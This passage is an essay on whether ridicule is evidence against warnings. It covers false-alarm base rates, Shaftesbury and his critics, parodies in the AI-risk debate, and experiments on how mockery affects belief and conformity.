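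Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues had counted some risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as facts or ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real. The entry for monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators consider safe for most people, seems open to this objection.

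Still, the 28 real risks include global warming, mercury in fish, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. If Cox was right about half of the 28, and all the other cases were false alarms, 14 of the 88 warnings, or about one in six, would still have been true, even though critics had picked them out as false.

The study does not give a base rate for warnings in general. The critics would not have listed warnings that nobody disputes, such as those about lead in petrol, and they mostly passed over scares that faded before any official noticed. Hansen and Tickner also admit that other researchers might have sorted the cases differently. The list does show that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is poor evidence that it was one.

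### Catastrophes that did not happen

Warnings about the end of civilisation have a worse record. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of them in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared that radioactive fallout would sterilise the planet, that soot from burning cities would block the sun, that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and that industry would run out of metals or poison the world. Civilisation has survived, and Landau-Taylor concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply.

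He suggests that a common pattern begins when careful thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then use looser assumptions to vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the qualifications. The public loses interest when the apocalypse hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years. He sees the fear of AI as the latest example, and thinks those who share it have gone from saying that disaster is possible to saying that it will happen soon.

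If Landau-Taylor is right that the public would embrace such stories whether or not they were true, then a warning's popularity is hardly any evidence for it, and no evidence against it. He accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess on its technical merits.

The items on his list also failed in different ways. The population forecast gave a date, which has passed. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation, but Landau-Taylor gives people like him credit for foreseeing the bombing of cities. The warnings about fallout and soot concerned the effects of a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor argues that both warnings rested on poor science, and he may be right, but the survival of civilisation doesn't show that.

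As with the CSIS commentary's list, a run of failed predictions is only weak evidence against a small chance of disaster. If ten such predictions each had a 26 per cent chance of coming true, all ten would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. Ten failures are therefore good evidence only that the true rate is below about a quarter.

Marc Andreessen goes further than Landau-Taylor. In a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, he writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic about the destruction of society or the world. If that is true, both harmless and harmful technologies have caused panic, and we can't tell from the panic over AI which kind AI is. One of his examples is the automobile. It did not destroy the world, but road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

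Some people argue from a single example. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Alexander discusses the claim that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He says that intelligent people sincerely expect such arguments to persuade, and he tries without much success to find a version that works. The argument might be that most technologies turn out well, but people also argue this way from overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies.

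The coffee story shows that some warnings are wrong, which hardly anyone disputes. It supports a conclusion about AI only if it represents a large number of similar cases, and showing that requires counting all of them, including the warnings that proved correct.

algon33 replies in *The doomers were right* that many old warnings came partly true. People who feared coffee houses, for example, said they would destroy society, when it would have been more accurate to say they would breed rebels. Charles II of England had that worry in 1675, when he ordered them to close because people were using them to spread scandal about his government. He gave in before the order took effect.

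### What the lists leave out

Anyone who compiles a list of past warnings has to work from what people remembered, and several kinds of case go missing.

People retell the ridiculed warnings that came true and forget the ones that were wrong, so collections of stories about vindicated outsiders overstate how often ridiculed warnings were right. Collections of failed predictions, such as the Pessimists Archive that Andreessen cites, have the opposite bias because their compilers look for fears that now seem silly.

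Another error is to mistake warnings that people acted on for false alarms. If 20 of 100 warnings are about real dangers and governments prevent 15 of those, a historian who counts only disasters will find five and may conclude that the other 95 warnings were false alarms. In the 1970s, for example, chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase the gases out. Hansen and Tickner found the ozone warning on a critic's list of false alarms and classed it as a real risk. Landau-Taylor counts smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as problems that industry proved perfectly able to solve, but he also reports that most wealthy countries made companies install the equipment to reduce pollution.

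Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, and Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this is a problem for the Brookhaven safety argument. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each face ten dangers in turn, and each danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 350 of the planets would survive all ten. Their inhabitants would look back on ten failed predictions of extinction, exactly as they would if the dangers had been imaginary. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from having survived. This problem affects only dangers that would kill everyone, or nearly everyone. A famine that killed a billion people would leave many others to record it, so the failure of the population forecast counts against similar forecasts in the ordinary way.

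These gaps distort the base rate in both directions, and nobody knows by how much. The other quantity, how often true warnings sound absurd, is even less certain. To estimate it, someone would have to choose a set of real harms without knowing how people had received the warnings, and then look up the reactions. The 28 real risks on Hansen and Tickner's list are a rough substitute, since critics chose them as supposed false alarms, not because people had laughed at them.

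Most of those 28 do not sound absurd. It is easy to believe that asbestos in schools or polluted air could make people ill. The claim that a deodorant can could damage the sky is a rare exception. So if someone says that a food additive will make people's bones dissolve overnight, the absurdity probably counts heavily against the claim, because real dangers from food additives seldom sound like that. There are few cases involving technologies unlike anything before them, but Soddy's weapon sounded absurd to a Nobel laureate and was real. Sounding absurd probably counts much less against a warning about that kind of technology.

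In the example with invented numbers, someone who would otherwise put a danger at 5 per cent, and who thinks that only one in twenty true warnings on that subject sounds absurd, should lower the figure to about 0.3 per cent. If he thinks that 60 per cent of true warnings sound absurd, he should lower it only to about 3.4 per cent. Neither case gives him grounds to treat the danger as zero.

### Columbus and Bozo the Clown

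People who are mocked sometimes present the mockery as a point in their favour. A reader of Yudkowsky's post answered this with a remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at Columbus, at Fulton (who built an early steamboat) and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Bozo was a character on American children's television, and Sagan's point was that being laughed at does not show that someone is right.

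In the example with 100,000 claims, even when 60 per cent of the true ones sounded absurd, they made up only 600 of the 89,700 claims that did. A person who boasts that everybody finds his warning absurd has only placed it among the 89,700, and he still needs to give a reason to think it is one of the 600. Columbus did not have a very good reason. His critics correctly thought that Asia was much too far away for him to reach by sailing west. He survived because another continent, which neither he nor they had expected, was in the way.

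## Can ridicule be an argument?

In 1709 the third Earl of Shaftesbury published *Sensus Communis*, an essay defending raillery, the good-humoured mockery of friends' opinions. He observed that solemn people readily laugh at beliefs they reject but object when anyone laughs at theirs. He thought this was unfair, and also unwise because people who shield a belief from scrutiny may not notice that it is false. He wrote that truth "may bear all Lights", and he counted ridicule as one of the lights in which a belief should be examined.

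Other writers soon turned this into the slogan that ridicule is the test of truth. Aldridge, in *Shaftesbury and the Test of Truth* (1945), points out that Shaftesbury never wrote those words, and that his critic George Berkeley was the first in the dispute to use them. Shaftesbury came close when he asked why people are "so afraid to stand the Test of Ridicule", in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Shaftesbury on the True Test of Bravery*. Aldridge thinks he meant a test of people's manner, which would expose false solemnity, rather than a test of whether their opinions are true. But Shaftesbury also called ridicule a "Manner of Proof", so his wording doesn't settle the question.

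### Shaftesbury and his critics

Shaftesbury's best argument is that solemnity protects bad reasoning. A speaker with a grave voice and a severe expression awes his listeners into accepting misleading arguments that they would question if he seemed more relaxed. Joking puts both sides on equal terms. He thought that ridicule, unlike fear, could not make people lose their reason.

He was defending only the freedom of friends who know one another well, and he thought nobody should laugh at the public to its face. He also held jokes to a test, crediting the ancient rhetorician Gorgias with the rule that a subject which cannot bear raillery is suspicious, and a joke which cannot bear serious examination is false wit.

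Shaftesbury knew that people could laugh at the wrong thing. He imagined an Ethiopian who arrives in Venice during carnival, having never seen a European. When the visitor discovers that everyone is wearing a mask, he laughs with good reason. But if he then mistakes a bare, pale face for another mask and laughs at it, he becomes ridiculous himself.

Berkeley, in *Alciphron* (1732), answered that people "in a laughing fit" may applaud ridicule they will find contemptible once they recover. The clergyman John Brown replied at much greater length in *Essays on the Characteristics* (1751), arguing that ridicule is a kind of eloquence. An orator can make a thing seem pitiful or frightening, and a wit can make it seem contemptible, but in each case we have to use reason to find out whether it really is. Brown wrote that truth can bear every light "but a false one", which distorts it as water makes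 a straight stick look crooked when half of it is submerged.

Brown also appealed to experience. He said that courtiers and fox-hunters laugh at each other, and that every religious sect had successfully ridiculed its rivals. Since the sects' doctrines contradicted one another, he argued, ridicule must have helped to keep some false ones alive. The painter Allan Ramsay replied that ridicule is meant to damage its target, not to support the mocker's own doctrine, just as a captain who fires on another warship doesn't expect the shot to mend his own rigging. Ramsay was right that mocking one doctrine doesn't support another, but Brown could have argued instead that ridicule sometimes discredits true doctrines. If one sect affirms something and another denies it, one of them is right, so if both have been laughed out of favour somewhere, ridicule has discredited a true doctrine.

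Aldridge suggests Shaftesbury might have answered that ridicule succeeds only against false beliefs, even though everyone thinks his own jokes succeed. But then nobody could use ridicule to test a belief, because people would have to know whether the belief was false before they could tell whether the joke had succeeded.

Both sides claimed Socrates as an example. In *The Clouds*, a comedy of 423 BC, Aristophanes showed him travelling through the air and talking nonsense. Shaftesbury thought the play had only improved Socrates's reputation. Brown quoted Plato's account of the trial at which Athens condemned Socrates to death. In it Socrates says he fears his old accusers more than the men prosecuting him, and the only old accuser he can identify is a comic playwright. Jeremiah Dyson, a defender of ridicule, had already objected that Socrates's enemies waited some twenty years after the play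 to accuse him. Nobody can now say how much harm the play did. Brown thought the answer hardly mattered, because if dishonest ridicule had failed once, that would not show that it always fails.

Brown was right that a successful joke is not proof. It is evidence against an opinion only to the extent that jokes succeed more often against false opinions than against true ones, and he gave good reasons to doubt that the difference is large. But he did not refute Shaftesbury's claim about solemnity. Forbidding jokes about a belief also makes the belief harder to question. And Shaftesbury had already conceded that a joke must survive serious examination, so the remaining problem is how to examine a joke.

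### Rewriting the joke

One way to test whether a joke makes an argument is to try restating it as premises and a conclusion that its target could dispute. Carl Sagan's remark that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown passes easily, because it offers a counterexample to the idea that being laughed at is a sign of being right, and a mocked outsider could dispute the comparison. Brian Cox's insult to people who feared the Large Hadron Collider fails, because it gave them no premise to dispute.

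Shaftesbury provided a good example in his mock reply to a follower of Thomas Hobbes, who insists that everyone is selfish by nature. Shaftesbury thanks the man for his instruction and asks why he is so concerned about other people. Without the irony, the reply goes like this:

1. You are taking trouble, and even running risks, to warn us that everyone is selfish.
2. A purely selfish person would keep this to himself, because trusting people are easier to exploit.
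3. Therefore you are not purely selfish, and your theory is false.

The follower of Hobbes can answer the joke by disputing its second premise, and the joke may fail as a result. A selfish man might want to be famous, or he might want his neighbours to support a strong government that would protect him too.

An argument can pass the test and still be bad. The joke about a giant sawing the continents apart depends on the premise "if the continents were once joined, a giant separated them". Nobody would accept that premise if it were stated plainly, so rewriting the joke shows what is wrong with it.

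A charitable reader could also invent an argument for almost any joke, so the premises should come from the joke or its context. If the joke persuades people and a plain statement of the same argument doesn't, something other than the premises persuaded them, perhaps the speaker's tone or the listeners' own dislike of the target.

### Gaunilo's island

In the 1070s the monk Anselm, later Archbishop of Canterbury, argued that God's existence follows from the idea of God. He defined God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even a fool who denies God understands those words, so the thing they describe exists at least in the fool's mind. If it existed only there, one could conceive of something greater, namely the same thing existing in reality. But nothing greater can be conceived, so it must exist in reality too.

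Another monk, Gaunilo, replied on behalf of the fool. He described a lost island richer and more delightful than any other. Anyone can understand the description, so the island exists in the mind. An island that existed in reality would be more excellent than one that was only imagined, so the most excellent island must exist in reality. Gaunilo said that if somebody argued this way to him, he would think the man was joking, or wouldn't know which of them was the bigger fool.

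This is ridicule, and it is also an argument:

1. If Anselm's reasoning proves that God exists, the same reasoning proves that the perfect island exists.
2. The reasoning does not prove that the perfect island exists.
3. Therefore Anselm's reasoning does not prove that God exists.

Gaunilo's parody works like a reductio ad absurdum. It can show that an argument fails without identifying the bad step, so it helps a person who is sure the argument fails but cannot find the flaw. Anselm could answer the parody by attacking its first premise, whereas David Lewis had no way to answer an incredulous stare.

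Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that an island is not such a thing. He joked that if Gaunilo could make the reasoning fit anything else, he would find him the lost island and give it to him. He also had Gaunilo's criticism copied out with his own book so readers could judge for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga later offered a reason for the difference. However good an island is, another could have more palm trees, so "the greatest conceivable island" may not describe anything, while knowledge may have a maximum, since nobody can know more than everything. Other critics have tried parodies that avoid this objection, such as a being than which nothing worse can be conceived. These critics and defenders disagree about whether the parody is really parallel to the original argument, which is the right question to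 ask about any parody.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, uses the same method in the dispute over AI. It gives seven arguments that no machine can be larger than a human. Its stated subject is never machine intelligence, but each argument closely resembles one that people use to deny that machines could become more intelligent than humans.

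The parody's opening argument is that biologists do not understand how a human body grows to its full size, so engineers will never build anything bigger. This depends on the general premise that if nobody understands how people come to have some quality, nobody can build a machine with more of it. Cranes show that the premise is false, so here the parody works as well as any other counterexample. A sceptic who relied on that premise to argue that machines cannot surpass human intelligence now has to find a narrower one that holds for intelligence but not for size, and give reasons for it.

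"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a parody, also argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others. Alexander makes the parody's point directly in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He argues that words can be vague in borderline cases, such as whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, and still be clear in extreme cases, such as whether a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

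The parody shows that a vague word can support a definite comparison, but not that intelligence is enough like size for the same to hold. A cruise ship is bigger than a person by every ordinary measure of size. If mental abilities were unrelated, a machine could improve at one without improving at the rest, and there might never be such a clear case of a machine "more intelligent than people". Alexander therefore also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. Pinker can dispute that evidence, or what it implies about abilities that benchmarks do not measure, but the parody alone would have given him no reason to change his mind about whether mental abilities are related.

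Three more of the arguments have flaws that are easy to see when the subject is size. The first is that people can stand on chairs, put on thick sweaters or form human towers up to 12 metres high, so there is no limit to how large they can be and no machine could be larger. The second is that a machine and a person together are always larger than the machine alone. The third is that machines could never be large in the deeper sense in which someone is "larger than life". None of these arguments makes a falling crane less dangerous to the person under it. Likewise, a machine might lack consciousness, or "true" intelligence, and still outwit people.

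In the last argument, Garfinkel and colleagues move quickly from quantum mechanics to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, and then say that the remaining details are too dense for a general audience. Their target appears to be people such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Critics have disputed Penrose's premises, but Garfinkel and colleagues replace them with gibberish, so a reader who laughs learns nothing about where Penrose went wrong. The only argument a reader can extract is that some writers use mathematics to hide gaps in their reasoning, which is true but does not show that Penrose did.

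The other parodies also persuade partly because of what readers already know. The arguments about size are obviously bad because everyone has seen a machine larger than a person. But nobody in 2017 had seen a machine more intelligent than people in general, so readers' certainty that large machines are possible should not carry over to machines of that kind. The seven parodies can show only that certain arguments for impossibility fail. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues joke about why they had to prove impossibility. They write that many academics who worry about supersized machines agree that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but think improbable events are worth preparing for, a position that has also led people to favour seatbelts.

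### The comedian, the cat and the visitors in robes

Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. He first explains the argument he opposes, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to this argument, minds exist and are made of ordinary matter, minds much better than ours are possible, computers can still become much faster, and an artificial mind would run at their speed. Such a mind would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals were, so it might quickly become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

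Cegłowski then imagines researchers building a robot comedian. They leave it alone for a weekend, and it redesigns itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. On Monday it greets them with a joke and they die laughing, as does everybody else. Cegłowski says he is telling this story to "vaccinate" his audience against Bostrom's argument.

The story resembles Gaunilo's island, but the island worked partly because Anselm agreed that nobody could prove the existence of a perfect island by defining it. Bostrom would not agree that the comedian is harmless, because he claims that a powerful enough machine could be deadly even if its goal sounded silly. His own example is a machine that makes paper clips, so he could accept the comedian as another illustration. The audience learns that the conclusion sounds ridiculous, but not which premise is false.

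Cegłowski then attacks the premises, and most of these jokes can be rewritten as arguments. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier. The argument is that Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat but could not make it obey, so superior intelligence does not guarantee control. This is sound, and it refutes anyone who thinks that a superintelligent machine would automatically get its way. But it doesn't show that intelligence gives little control. People decide where cats live and whether they breed. Hawking's cat also could not understand what he said, whereas a machine could talk to people in their own language. Cegłowski adds that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s, which supports the same modest conclusion but doesn't show that emus are safe from humans.

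Cegłowski says that his former roommate, the most brilliant person he ever met, spent his time lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*, so a very intelligent machine might not want to improve itself or conquer anything either. The example shows that someone can be intelligent without being ambitious, but engineers who want a machine to get things done will try not to build one without ambition. Cegłowski makes a better argument that much of what people can do depends on a whole civilisation. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* had a brilliant professor among them and still could not build a boat, and he thinks Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could do everything alone, but it has less force if the machine can hire people, order parts and use the internet.

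One of his jokes supports the other side. He asks how people who cannot even build a secure webcam could give a self-improving machine reliable moral values when they would have only one chance. If the premises are true, anyone who does build such a machine will probably get its values wrong, which is what Bostrom feared.

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski defends judging an idea by the people who hold it. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say a UFO is coming in two years. A listener who takes what Cegłowski calls the inside view considers their arguments, and after an hour may find them irrefutable. A listener who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that the visitors belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks people who fear AI also show the marks of a religion. They expect a godlike being, say everyone must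 act at once, ask for money, and offer several kinds of immortality.

This too can be rewritten as an argument: groups with these marks are usually wrong, people who fear AI have these marks, and so they are probably wrong. The argument is reasonable for a listener who cannot judge the technical case. Cegłowski says he is such a listener. He recalls once parking under a streetlight after listening to late-night radio programmes, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander's experience with Velikovsky, which supports keeping one's earlier estimate of the risk but not lowering it.

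The argument also depends on which of the visitors' traits the listener counts as evidence. Speaking in unison is rare among people with good forecasts, so it is strong evidence against a forecast. Urgency and requests for money are much weaker evidence, because epidemiologists and the astronomers who searched for asteroids also spoke urgently and asked for money. Cegłowski opens the talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls that "a legitimate concern", although they too were discussing the end of the world. He accepts it because they understood the relevant physics, so he is judging the content of their argument. The robes, which do most to make the visitors in his example laughable, have no counterpart among people who fear AI.

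Some of his complaints are about what the belief does to people. He says that it makes them grandiose and power-hungry, and that some Silicon Valley leaders behave like the machine they fear. That may be a good reason to keep them away from power, but the belief could still be true. The supersized-machine parody includes a similar argument, that evolution made people fear anything larger than themselves, so machines larger than people cannot exist. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false, and the same applies to Landau-Taylor's account of why the public embraces stories of apocalypse.

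Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again almost ten years later, repeating the cat, the "nerd Apocalypse" and the line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers". Cegłowski had said that the risk was inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology", but Boing Boing's quotation stops before those four words. The omission makes a claim about 2016, which later experiments could overturn, sound like a claim about a permanent defect in the subject.

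### Claims that are said to merit only mockery

Some people would reject the demand that ridicule be rewritable as an argument. They say that certain claims deserve only mockery, because an audience that sees a claim answered seriously will think it is worth answering. This objection has some merit. If a geographer agrees to debate a man who thinks the Earth is flat, people who see the poster may assume that geographers are divided.

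When the French Prophets, a group of religious enthusiasts, appeared in London, the showmen of Bartholomew Fair mocked them in a puppet show. Shaftesbury thought this protected the Church better than persecution would. Mocking harmless eccentrics is certainly better than imprisoning them. The hymn writer Isaac Watts agreed that persecution proves nothing, but he asked why mockery should be a better test of truth. Watts thought a playwright could make ordinary moral duties look foolish too.

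Shaftesbury then weakened his own case by suggesting that Catholic priests might have held back the Reformation if they had mocked the Protestants instead of burning them, and that puppet shows might have done early Christianity more harm than persecution did. Brown noticed that a member of the Church of England could hardly use these examples to argue that ridicule helps people find the truth. The same mockery would work against both false prophets and reformers, so somebody has to decide beforehand which of them is being mocked.

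The main objection to saying that a claim merits only mockery is that this assumes the claim is worthless, which is the very thing in dispute. The mockery gives someone who doubts that verdict no reason to accept it. A defender can reply that the claim had already been judged worthless and that the mockery merely relies on that judgment. This reply is fair when people have answered the claim and a doubter can find the answer. Someone who laughs at the flat Earth, for example, can explain why ships disappear hull first over the horizon.

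Even then, it doesn't follow that people should mock the claim, because they can also refuse to treat it as respectable by saying nothing. The historian Deborah Lipstadt refuses to debate people who deny the Holocaust because she thinks a debate would present denial as a respectable opinion. But when the denier David Irving sued her for libel, her defence had historians check his claims against his sources in detail, and in 2000 the judge found that he had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. People with doubts can therefore still read an answer to the deniers, even though she won't debate them.

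## What does ridicule do to audiences and to people who might speak?

Shaftesbury thought ridicule would help expose false beliefs, and Brown thought it could also discredit true ones, but neither could measure its effect on an audience. Researchers in psychology and communication have since run experiments, some of which tested how people respond to a mocking reply. Others tested how people behave after watching someone mock another person, since they may then keep an unusual opinion to themselves.

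### Mocking a conspiracy theory

Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) tested ridicule as a reply to a conspiracy theory in an online experiment in Hungary in late 2014, reported in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*. They recruited 813 adults and analysed the answers of the 709 who listened to the recordings to the end. Participants first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews secretly control the world and that bankers and the European Union exploit Hungary, then rated their agreement with eight statements based on it.

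The researchers next played each person one of four recordings, chosen at random. The rational reply used figures to dispute the speech and pointed out its contradictions, such as how a group could have so much influence yet stay hidden. The ridiculing reply mocked the same contradictions and portrayed believers as the sort of people who think lizard men are in charge. The empathetic reply warned against scapegoating and compared the accusations against Jews to those early Christians had faced. The fourth recording was a weather forecast, for comparison. Everyone then rated the statements again.

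The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Recording | Listeners | Fall in belief (d) | Difference from the forecast group afterwards (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 172 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Ridiculing | 178 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
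| Empathetic | 186 | 0.05, could be chance | 0.10, could be chance |
| Weather forecast | 173 | No real change | |

Ridicule and rational argument each lowered belief in the theory by about three points on a scale from 8 to 88. People who heard the rational argument believed the theory significantly less than those who heard the forecast. For people who heard the ridicule, the difference from the forecast group narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). The two effects were too similar for an experiment of this size to show whether argument worked better than ridicule.

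Orosz and colleagues think that ridicule works because listeners want to distance themselves from a group that looks foolish. But their ridiculing speech also pointed out logical flaws, so some listeners may have been responding to the argument rather than the mockery. To separate the two, researchers would need a recording that mocked believers without giving any reason to disagree with them. The experiment, like Hoes and Gilardi's with headlines about AI, measured opinions within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Participants also gave their first ratings straight after the conspiracy speech, so the replies may partly have undone that speech's influence rather than weakened beliefs people had held for years.

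Orosz and colleagues also cite a story about the Ku Klux Klan. In the 1940s, Stetson Kennedy made the Klan's secret handshakes and passwords public, and within two weeks, the story goes, recruitment fell to zero because nobody wanted to join a laughing stock. This is poor evidence, because Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who had made the story famous in *Freakonomics*, later reported that Kennedy had embellished his account of his work against the Klan.

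### Humorous and serious corrections

*Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (Vraga, Kim and Cook, 2019) compared two ways of correcting false claims on social media. One explained the faulty reasoning, and the other used humour. The study tested both on misinformation about climate change, gun control and the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Both reduced false beliefs about the vaccine, but neither did for climate change or gun control. The subject therefore mattered more than the choice between logic and humour, perhaps because people's views on climate change and guns are more closely tied to their politics.

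The tone of a correction may also matter little. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) advise people to correct misinformation on social media in whatever tone feels comfortable, as long as they provide facts. This advice allows for a rude correction if it is informative, but doesn't support insults alone.

Researchers disagree about how mockery affects committed believers. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of former conspiracy theorists, concludes that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. Its participants are well placed to describe how mockery feels, but people often misremember why they changed their minds. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, however, cites a study in which humorous corrections worked better on people who already believed the false information. In the Hungarian experiment, rational argument worked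 on both strong and weak believers.

None of these methods changes minds dramatically. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that about half of the interventions tested were brief priming tasks, such as ones that encourage analytical thinking. Ten of those 15 tasks changed beliefs significantly, but most of the effects were small. The Hungarian results are therefore fairly typical.

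*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and found only a weak effect overall. This is not unusual, since most choices about how to present a persuasive message have small effects. The average covers many kinds of humour, including advertisements that ridicule no one. It is good evidence that adding a joke rarely changes a message's persuasiveness much, but it provides little evidence about the effect of showing contempt for an opponent.

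### Do jokes stop people from arguing back?

A joke might persuade people by making them less critical. Dannagal Young, a communication researcher, tested this in 2008 with late-night television jokes about politicians. People produced fewer counter-arguments to the jokes than to serious versions of the same criticisms. She considered two possible reasons. Understanding a joke takes mental effort, which may leave less for criticism. Or people may see no point in arguing with something that isn't meant seriously.

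If the second reason is right, a joke should also be easy to disregard. Robin Nabi and two colleagues found signs of this in *All Joking Aside* (2007), in which students read comic material on social issues by Chris Rock or Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier liked the comedian more and argued with him less, but were also more likely to discount what he said as just a joke. These tendencies worked against each other, so the humour did little to change opinions at first. The researchers also found some evidence of a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive after a delay. This can happen if people remember the claim but forget why they discounted it.

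These experiments tested political comedy, and none involved someone giving a warning. But if the results carry over, a joke about a frightening forecast may give listeners the impression that someone has answered the forecast, even though they never considered whether the joke was fair. An experiment that measures opinions only once, right after the joke, could miss some of the effect.

People who repeat a joke may persuade themselves. Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?*, review two sets of experiments. In the first, hearing disparaging jokes about men or lawyers did not change people's attitudes towards those groups. In the second, people who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype as stupid, expressed more negative stereotypes of that group afterwards than people who had recited other jokes. The two sets used different targets, so the contrast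 between hearing and telling is only suggestive. Someone who passes on a joke about doomsayers may be affected more like the people who recited jokes than the people who listened.

### Watching someone else being mocked

Leslie Janes and James Olson also studied bystanders. They published two experiments in 2000 as "Jeer Pressure" and described them again in 2010 in *Is It You or Is It Me?*.

In the first experiment, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. In one he made fun of another man, for example by saying that a lonely hearts club had turned the man away because it wasn't that desperate. In another he told the same jokes about himself. In the third his jokes had no target. The experimenters then gave everyone three tasks:

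- To measure conformity, they asked participants to rate how funny some cartoons were. The rating sheet showed scores supposedly left by earlier participants, which were fake and gave the least funny cartoons the highest marks.
- To measure fear of failure, they had participants throw rings onto a peg from any distance they liked. People who are afraid of failing tend to stand very close, where they can hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing.
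- To measure creativity, they asked for unusual uses for a brick.

People who had watched the comedian mock someone else conformed more to the fake scores than the other two groups did, and more of them stood very near the peg or very far from it. The three groups were equally creative.

The second experiment replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre. The instructor made mistakes, and either he mocked himself for them or his assistant mocked him in the same words. A third version had no mocking remarks. Again, people who had seen one person mock another conformed more and showed more fear of failure. Relative to neutral words, they also recognised words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" faster than the other groups did, which suggests that they were thinking about rejection. Statistically, these thoughts accounted for the increased fear of failure but not for the increased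 conformity. Janes and Olson suggest that people may conform to avoid standing out, without specifically fearing rejection.

The design isolates the effect of the target well, because only the target of the jokes changed. It is also striking that ridicule had any effect, since the people in the videos were recorded and could not have mocked the participants. But agreeing with strangers about a cartoon does no harm, whereas a scientist who keeps quiet about a danger may be neglecting a duty. The experiments show that watching ridicule can make people more cautious for a few minutes, but not that it silences people who have something important to say.

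In a third experiment, participants watched a professor teach haiku. Those who saw him gently make fun of himself later did better on a creativity test than those who saw him mock someone else or heard no jokes. The last two groups did equally well. None of the three experiments found evidence that watching ridicule makes people less inventive. If ridicule harms discussion, it may do so by making people less willing to disagree openly, rather than by reducing the number of ideas they have.

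The pressure to conform can also be useful. In an earlier experiment that Janes and Olson describe, university students received one of three handouts about their course reading. Students whose handout had cartoons ridiculing people who skipped the reading did better on a surprise quiz than those whose handout had plain insults or a gentle reminder. Janes and Olson suggest that it is hard to object to a joke without seeming a bad sport. This may help explain why people who are mocked for a warning often struggle to reply.

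### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view but hide it because each thinks the others reject it. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported an example from Princeton University, where students were on average less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they thought other students were. Students could see others drinking without knowing about their doubts.

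Ridicule might contribute by making people wait for more colleagues to speak before they do. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 60 of them privately think that some danger deserves study. Five say so regardless. The other 55 each assume that the number of colleagues who have spoken is the number who agree. If nobody mocks the idea, seeing five others speak may be enough to make them speak too, and then all 60 do. If people do mock it, each of the 55 may want to see at least 30 others speak first. They see only five, so all 55 stay silent. An outsider would think that only five researchers were worried, even though the ridicule has changed nobody's opinion about the danger.

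This makes it harder for a layman to learn from experts. He might reason that if a danger were real, more specialists would mention it. That inference is good only if worried specialists usually speak up. In the example with ridicule, 55 of the 60 worried researchers are silent, along with all 40 of the unworried ones, so he can hardly tell from a researcher's silence whether she is worried.

Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim studied this kind of silence about climate change in *Climate of Silence* (2016). People who were concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly thought others did not share their concern. They expected to seem less competent, which mattered more to them than whether others would like them. Ridicule can easily cause that fear because it often presents its target as a fool.

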